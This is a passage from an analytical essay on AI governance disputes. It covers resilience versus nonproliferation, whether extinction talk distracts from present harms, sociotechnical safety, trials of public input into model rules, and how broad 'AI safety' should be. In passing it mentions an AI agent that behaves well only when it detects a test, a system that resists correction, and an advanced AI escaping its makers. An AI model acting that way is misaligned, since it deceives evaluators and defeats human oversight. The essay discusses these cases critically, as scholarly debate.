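Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, address this question in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare two strategies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people have powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience means assuming that dangerous abilities will spread and preparing society to withstand and recover from the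 damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because a harmful request to a model often looks the same as a harmless one. A persuasive email may be for an advertisement or a scam, and a model that refuses to write either blocks legitimate uses. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the scam whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if everyone relies on a few companies' models, a single weakness affects everyone, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows.

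They admit that their strategy of encouraging open models and competition would help against ordinary misuse but might "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence", while central control would help against superintelligence but make concentrated power worse. They call this tension inescapable and advise pursuing openness cautiously, with readiness to change course. They can accept the trade-off because they regard catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI that acts against its makers' intentions, as speculative. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. A reader who thinks the risk is substantial will see the same trade-off as reckless, so the dispute about power depends on how likely each side thinks catastrophic misalignment is.

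In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor argued against emergency restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

- it restricts something because of harms that people only anticipate;
- it falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
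- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order.

They want stronger justification for such measures but don't rule them out. They think nonproliferation would take a great deal of effort and achieve little. Controls on nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no ingredient that is similarly hard to get. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so restricting access would delay the spread of AI capabilities only by that long. In their view, governments should spend that time on better defences for hospitals, schools and power grids and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

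The argument about months is strong for misuse, because that danger depends heavily on when a model becomes widely available. It is weaker for a rogue AI. The danger that the most advanced system will escape its makers would probably appear first inside a leading laboratory, so rules for those few laboratories could help even if everyone else caught up within the year. Narayanan and Kapoor rate some such rules as mild, including voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

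They acknowledge that resilience is also hard to achieve in practice, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government has been bad at all three. They suspect this is why a quick order from the White House looks attractive.

Narayanan also seems to have changed his mind about precaution since 2023. He, Lazar and Howard accepted the precautionary principle in their essay, but by 2025 he and Kapoor agreed with scholars who thought precaution poorly suited to AI because AI's risks are so hard to identify in advance.

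Lazar shares their fear of concentrated power, but in his 2026 slides he bases it on a different view of the technology. He worries that governments will centralise authority to control dangerous AI, whereas the 2023 charge was about particular executives and the rules they proposed. He also concedes that centralisation might avert the worst risks, which Howard denied, and so presents either choice as a real sacrifice.

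Lazar finds it "not remotely plausible" to call AI itself a normal technology, and says nothing else has ever come close to it. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor only that AI's effect on society will depend on people and institutions as well as the technology's raw power. He expects slow institutions to block many of AI's benefits without slowing its most serious risks. That is a problem for resilience, which depends on those institutions.

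Lazar's own remedy is to decentralise the AI agents people use. With Kapoor and the legal scholar Noam Kolt, he has argued for "agent advocates", agents that work for the user. They argue that agents controlled by the dominant platforms would increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave those platforms. Agent advocates might limit companies' power over their customers, but they would do much less to limit the power of a government that takes control of the most capable models in the name of safety.

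Lazar, Howard and Narayanan therefore still agree, as in their 2023 essay, that measures against extinction can concentrate power, but they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. They have made a good case against broad licensing and bans on open models. They haven't shown that every rule aimed at extreme risk favours the industry, and some companies evidently didn't believe that every such rule would. When California considered a safety bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, self-interested companies were among its opponents, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. The governor vetoed it, partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI firms.

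### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Lazar and colleagues said that present harms should come first, which is advice about priorities. The distraction hypothesis is the causal claim that talking about extinction reduces the attention or money present harms get. Howard came closer to that claim in July 2023, when he warned against letting "sci-fi scenarios" distract people from "immediate real harms".

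The advice could be sound even if the hypothesis is false, because a foundation with $10 million to spend must choose between projects whether or not newspaper stories about extinction influence its choice. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives roughly this version of the advice, putting more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. The advice also doesn't follow automatically from the hypothesis, because if extinction is the greater danger, giving lesser dangers somewhat less attention may be justified.

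The best test so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

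Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts: one group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

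Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three experiments, the researchers asked whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though there was only weak evidence of this in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

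One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found a rise of 0.11 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. A calculation from the uncorrected p-value shows that this result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely. But the third experiment included no Britons, and it asked people to rate every statement, while the second gave them only one of each kind. The earlier result was probably chance, though a small effect, or one confined to Britain, could still exist.

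The experiments are strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or fraud, although participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has had years of such coverage. The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could worry more about every risk at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill or a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between risks.

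Evidence about institutions is thinner and older. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on indicators that Grunewald collected in 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the extinction-risk camp. He found that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations had mostly held steady or risen since the spring, when extinction was in the news. AI ethics groups were also still receiving funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant.

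Grunewald also reported evidence on the other side, noting that three of the four roundtables about risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk. He gave this some weight, but less than the executive order, because an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers. He considered each indicator weak on its own. They covered only a few months, and ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, so groups working on present harms might have gained even more without the extinction statement.

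Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the Distraction Argument, their name for the popular form of this complaint, is "largely unsupported". They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing a bill on catastrophic risk, and that companies have their own reasons to fix embarrassing failures. Google, for example, took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. They accept that some trade-offs are real. A team worried about bias might spend time cleaning training data, which a team worried about rogue AI might think pointless. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. That is a reason to check how they chose their examples, though the examples themselves are on the public record.

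By late 2025, some people who feared extinction had concluded that it was a poor subject for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

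The test measured which messages people found persuasive, so it can't show whether attention to one subject displaces attention to another. But it makes it less plausible that talk of extinction greatly distracts the public from other harms, since people who are barely moved by such talk are unlikely to forget about their jobs because of it. Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for advocacy and campaign organisations, recommend talking about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce extreme risks. If campaigners who fear extinction follow that advice, they will give present harms more publicity. People who care about those harms for their own sake would still have to make sure that the resulting laws addressed them.

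## Who decides what "safe" means? The sociotechnical argument

Even if campaigners agree to push for one law against both extreme risks and present harms, somebody still has to decide which harms count as safety problems and whose advice to take. Lazar and Nelson addressed this in their *Science* editorial, complaining that the engineers' agenda left "critical questions" unanswered.

A sociotechnical approach studies the people, institutions, incentives and power relations around an AI system. For a model that screens job applications, that means also studying the recruiter who reads the scores, the manager who wants 200 applications processed a day, and the law on whether a rejected applicant can appeal. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues cite the editorial and apply the idea to superintelligence as well as current systems, so the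 term covers more than present harms.

People who call for sociotechnical safety usually defend some mixture of three claims:

1. Whether an AI system is safe depends on its setting as well as on the model.
2. The things worth protecting include rights, justice and democracy as well as life and health.
3. The people whom AI affects should help decide what researchers and companies work on.

Lazar and Nelson argue for the claims about setting and values, and their title, *AI safety on whose terms?*, suggests the claim about participation. A person could accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, an air-crash investigator looks at pilots' hours and airlines' budgets as well as at wings, but only to prevent crashes. Similarly, a constitutional court can protect people's rights without asking them which cases to hear.

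### A model that passes every test

Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are cheating. Its fraud model flags 900 of the cheats and, by mistake, 1% of the 99,000 honest claimants, which is 990 people. The model classifies 98.9% of claimants correctly and makes mistakes at the same rate for every ethnic group, so it passes its tests for accuracy and bias.

One agency has a caseworker phone each flagged person before doing anything else. Another agency buys the same model, stops payments the same day and lets people appeal, which takes four months. The second agency cuts off more honest people than cheats, and some of them lose their homes. A model with a tenth as many false alarms would reduce the number of wronged claimants to 99, but the phone call would protect most honest claimants without any change to the model.

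This is a good argument for the claim about setting, but it doesn't show that technical research matters less than people think. If an AI agent behaved well only when it detected a test, even a conscientious agency would be relying on false information about it. Lazar and Nelson's statement that "only" a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers is therefore most convincing if it means that technical work is not enough by itself. Lazar seems to mean that, since he has called for combining "deep technical work" with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

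Lazar and Nelson wrote in their editorial that people use unchecked digital technologies to enrich themselves and gain power "at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy", and that "[m]aking advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too" (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*).

Lazar gave a further reason in his 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Citing the editorial, he complained that ethicists who look only at the worst outcomes give no guidance for much likelier worlds, in which AI doesn't wipe out humanity but still changes society irreversibly. For example, a country might never face a rogue AI, yet hand so many public decisions to machines that no official remembers how to make them. This is a good reason for some people to study such worlds, but how many a funder should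 support depends on how likely the worst outcomes are and how much research could do about them.

The philosopher Travis LaCroix has since developed a similar view of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), he argues that people should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". A system can pursue exactly the goal its owner gave it, with the owner fully aware of what it is doing, and still sacrifice everyone else's interests. In predictive policing, he notes, the neighbourhoods most affected by a biased model have the least chance to correct it. He concludes that engineers can't solve alignment through design alone, and he is right wherever people's interests conflict. But an AI system that nobody could control would serve none of those people,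 and asking "for whom" would help little.

### The Stanford workshop

In November 2023, Lazar's lab and two Stanford centres held a two-day workshop for AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes each speaker's presentation.

Shazeda Ahmed, of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied AI safety researchers as a community. She described close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and a shared culture of online forums, forecasting and prize competitions. Shared beliefs helped the community grow and spread information quickly, but a group of similar people may not listen to outsiders.

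Shalaleh Rismani presented System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that would suit the benefits agency. An analyst first identifies the losses that people want to avoid, such as an honest family going without income. She then maps who or what controls each step, looks for unsafe actions, such as stopping a payment before anyone reads the file, and works out how each might happen. For example, a warning letter might go to an old address. The method is harder to apply to a chatbot that people can ask about anything, because the analyst needs to know which losses matter and have some control over the system.

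Outsiders can't do this kind of analysis without information from the companies. Rishi Bommasani presented an index that rated developers on 100 indicators of transparency. At that time, no developer disclosed how its flagship model affected the people and places where it was used. A regulator could have a full set of test scores and still not know whether the model's users were behaving like the first benefits agency or the second.

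### Why leaving people out can make them worse off

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued at the workshop that a mathematical result from technical AI safety is also a reason to include more people. The result comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which models a person who cares about several things but can instruct a robot about only some of them. One example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The site improves at first. Then the system keeps sacrificing variety and well-being for ever smaller gains, and the site becomes worse overall than when it started.

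Hadfield-Menell replaced one person's several wants with the wants of several people. Suppose that three groups each care about a different good and that society has 12 units of resources to divide, with 4 units going to each good at the start. An optimiser that counts only two of the groups, and counts them equally, will move to 6, 6 and 0. Besides missing out on the benefits of AI, the uncounted group loses what it already had, because the optimiser can only give the others more by taking from that group.

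Whether society loses overall depends on how much each unit is worth. If every unit is equally valuable, the total benefit is 12 before and after. If people value their first few units most, the total falls. For example, if each group's benefit is the square root of its units, the total drops from 6 to about 4.9.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- the goods compete for something limited, and pushing any one of them too far eventually costs more than it is worth;
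- the instructions leave something out and never change;
- the optimiser continues until it can't raise its score any further;
- the neglected good can fall very low before it hits a floor.

The floor determines whether the outcome is bad or disastrous. If the uncounted group could go into debt down to −12, the optimiser would continue to 12, 12 and −12. If a law guaranteed every group at least 3 units, the optimiser would have to stop at 4.5, 4.5 and 3. An institution outside the model can therefore limit the damage even if the engineers never fix the instructions.

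Some audience members objected that the argument might fail if the goods are not independent. If a counted group and the uncounted group drink from the same river, an optimiser that protects the water for the counted group will also protect it for the uncounted one. It is therefore an open question how often the argument applies to real systems.

An engineer could add the third group's good to the instructions without consulting anyone from that group, so the argument supports wider participation only if outsiders tend to overlook or mismeasure what excluded people care about. They often do, but the mathematics doesn't establish that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a single person and left the problem of combining several people's preferences to later work.

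Their remedies help the sociotechnical case more. One is for the system to leave alone whatever its instructions don't mention, which is difficult because nobody can list everything. The other is for a person to check the results regularly and change the instructions. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. That favours continuing oversight over a single consultation before launch. The system also has to let people change its instructions, and ensuring this is a classic problem of technical AI safety. Public participation would achieve little if the system resisted correction.

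### Two trials of public input

Researchers at two leading companies described attempts to let the public write rules for language models. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented STELA, in which researchers choose examples of a model's answers, focus groups discuss them, the researchers turn the discussion into rules, and experts review the result. The participants came from four groups that the researchers considered marginalised in the United States: women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos. Their rules differed in important ways from rules that developers had written, and they said taking part made them feel empowered. The trial compared sets of rules and didn't test whether a model that followed the new ones would treat anyone better.

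Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went on to train a model using Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model ranks possible answers by a written list of principles and developers use the rankings for further training. Anthropic's researchers had previously written the list themselves. For Collective Constitutional AI, a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on rules and proposed their own, and the rules with enough agreement went into a public constitution. The researchers then trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, and the first showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

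Encouragingly, this suggests that a company can use the public's rules without making its model worse. But the models' measured behaviour hardly differed, even though their constitutions differed significantly. Either the tests failed to detect what had changed, or rules added late in training have a limited effect. Nathan Lambert, who studies this kind of training, gave the workshop reasons to suspect that the effect is limited. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, one worry was that input at this stage comes too late to remove biases the model has already learned.

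Many at the workshop also doubted whether a developer could make its rules legitimate by running the consultation itself. *CALMA* (2025) notes that in STELA, researchers set the themes and selected the dialogues that participants judged. The Collective Constitutional AI team divided the work more evenly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) records that Huang and Siddarth ran the public consultation, while Deep Ganguli of Anthropic led the training and evaluation. But Ganguli was also one of the four people who turned the public's statements into the final constitution.

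Choosing rules by consensus creates another problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A rule that a small religious minority cares about intensely would fail if most participants found it pointless. That minority would be in much the same position as the group whose good the optimiser didn't count.

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser on AI, made a broader criticism. They welcomed such experiments but wrote that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because the company still decides where it wants input. The thousand Americans could tell Anthropic how its model should behave, but not whether to train it. Curtis and colleagues likewise warn of "democracy washing" and say that public deliberation needs real power over decisions about AI.

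### How broad should "AI safety" be?

Some people who fear extinction think that "AI safety" has become too broad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that people need one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly. He suspected that researchers who study bias were broadening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gave a milder version of the same advice, saying that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

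Albergotti agreed with them. He pointed out that the American agency that protects workers from injury doesn't also have to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs or cut carbon emissions. He feared that disputes over diversity in AI-generated pictures would turn conservatives against all AI safety work, including efforts to prevent bioweapons.

Nelson replied that the broad meaning of "safety" came first. She said that academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had laid the foundations of the field, and that Britain's new AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. She added that several of the broader issues, such as fraud against older people, had some support in both parties.

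The history is less clear than Nelson suggests. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that people have defined the field by catastrophic risk for as long as the phrase "AI safety" has existed. But they also cite an influential 2016 research agenda, with Dario Amodei as lead author, on harmful accidents in "real-world AI systems" generally. Both meanings are old, and a definition isn't useful just because it is old.

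Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore ask which definition would be best, and propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that large and small harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Under a narrow definition, conferences and governments would exclude useful experts before considering what they could contribute.

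They expect some readers to worry that extinction would get less attention. They reply that work on catastrophic risk would still come first whenever it did most to reduce harm, though they suspect that it often wouldn't. But they are comparing a narrow field with a broad one that ranks every project correctly, which would do better almost by definition. A real funder can count the unfair loan refusals that a project prevents but can't observe a small fall in the chance of extinction, so a broad field might drift towards whatever its funders can measure.

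Their definition also supports Lazar and Nelson less than it appears to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. If an unelected AI system ran a country's services better than its ministers had, and nobody was poorer or sicker as a result, a supporter of democracy would still object. But they would have to explain why losing self-government is itself a harm, or admit that safety isn't the only thing that matters.

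Brian Chen, of the research institute Data & Society, also opposed the broad meaning, but for the opposite reason to Yudkowsky. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), he feared that it would reduce political conflicts to paperwork. Warehouse workers who object to constant surveillance, for instance, might get an audit certifying that the surveillance software is unbiased. If he is right, people who want workers to have more power could get the broad definition accepted and still not achieve that.

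Yudkowsky and Aguirre are right that different problems need different names, and researchers who specialise will often do better work. But the name matters most when funding or a say in policy depends on it. A government with a £100 million fund for "AI safety" has to decide who may apply, and it shouldn't settle that by definition alone. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues for a broad definition on practical grounds, because people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures if they think safety is about nothing else. In 2024 Aguirre guessed that people would soon start using other adjectives, and Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

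### Is there a majority for building it?

Anyone who consults the public about a model's rules is assuming that the model should exist. Lazar and colleagues had already asked in May 2023 whether any democratic majority wanted god-like AI, and Lazar and Pascal developed that question into a full argument in 2024. They wrote that a few people at a few companies were making a choice that would affect everyone, and cited human cloning as proof that societies can decline to develop a technology.

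Lazar and Pascal also argued that solving the technical problem wouldn't be enough. If AGI governs better than people do, clubs, workplaces and government agencies will be tempted to let it carry out their decisions, then choose which problems to tackle, and finally set their priorities. Citizens could give up control this way without any AI going rogue. Lazar and Pascal doubt that human overseers would take it back, because decades of research on automation show that people supervise machines badly. If a public did choose AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones.

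It is unclear whose majority would count. American voters could stop American companies, but people in Kenya or Indonesia would live with the results without having a vote. An informed majority might also vote in favour, which would do little to reassure anyone who expected the technology to kill them.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including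 a Google DeepMind engineer who thought "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the current path. People who fear extinction and people who object to a few companies choosing everyone's future can therefore support the same bill, though it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

A bill with two sponsors doesn't show what most people want. In Lazar's 2026 slides, the first big question of AI governance is still whether "we" ought to build AGI at all. He calls it "obvious but under-examined", though "less so now the backlash has begun".
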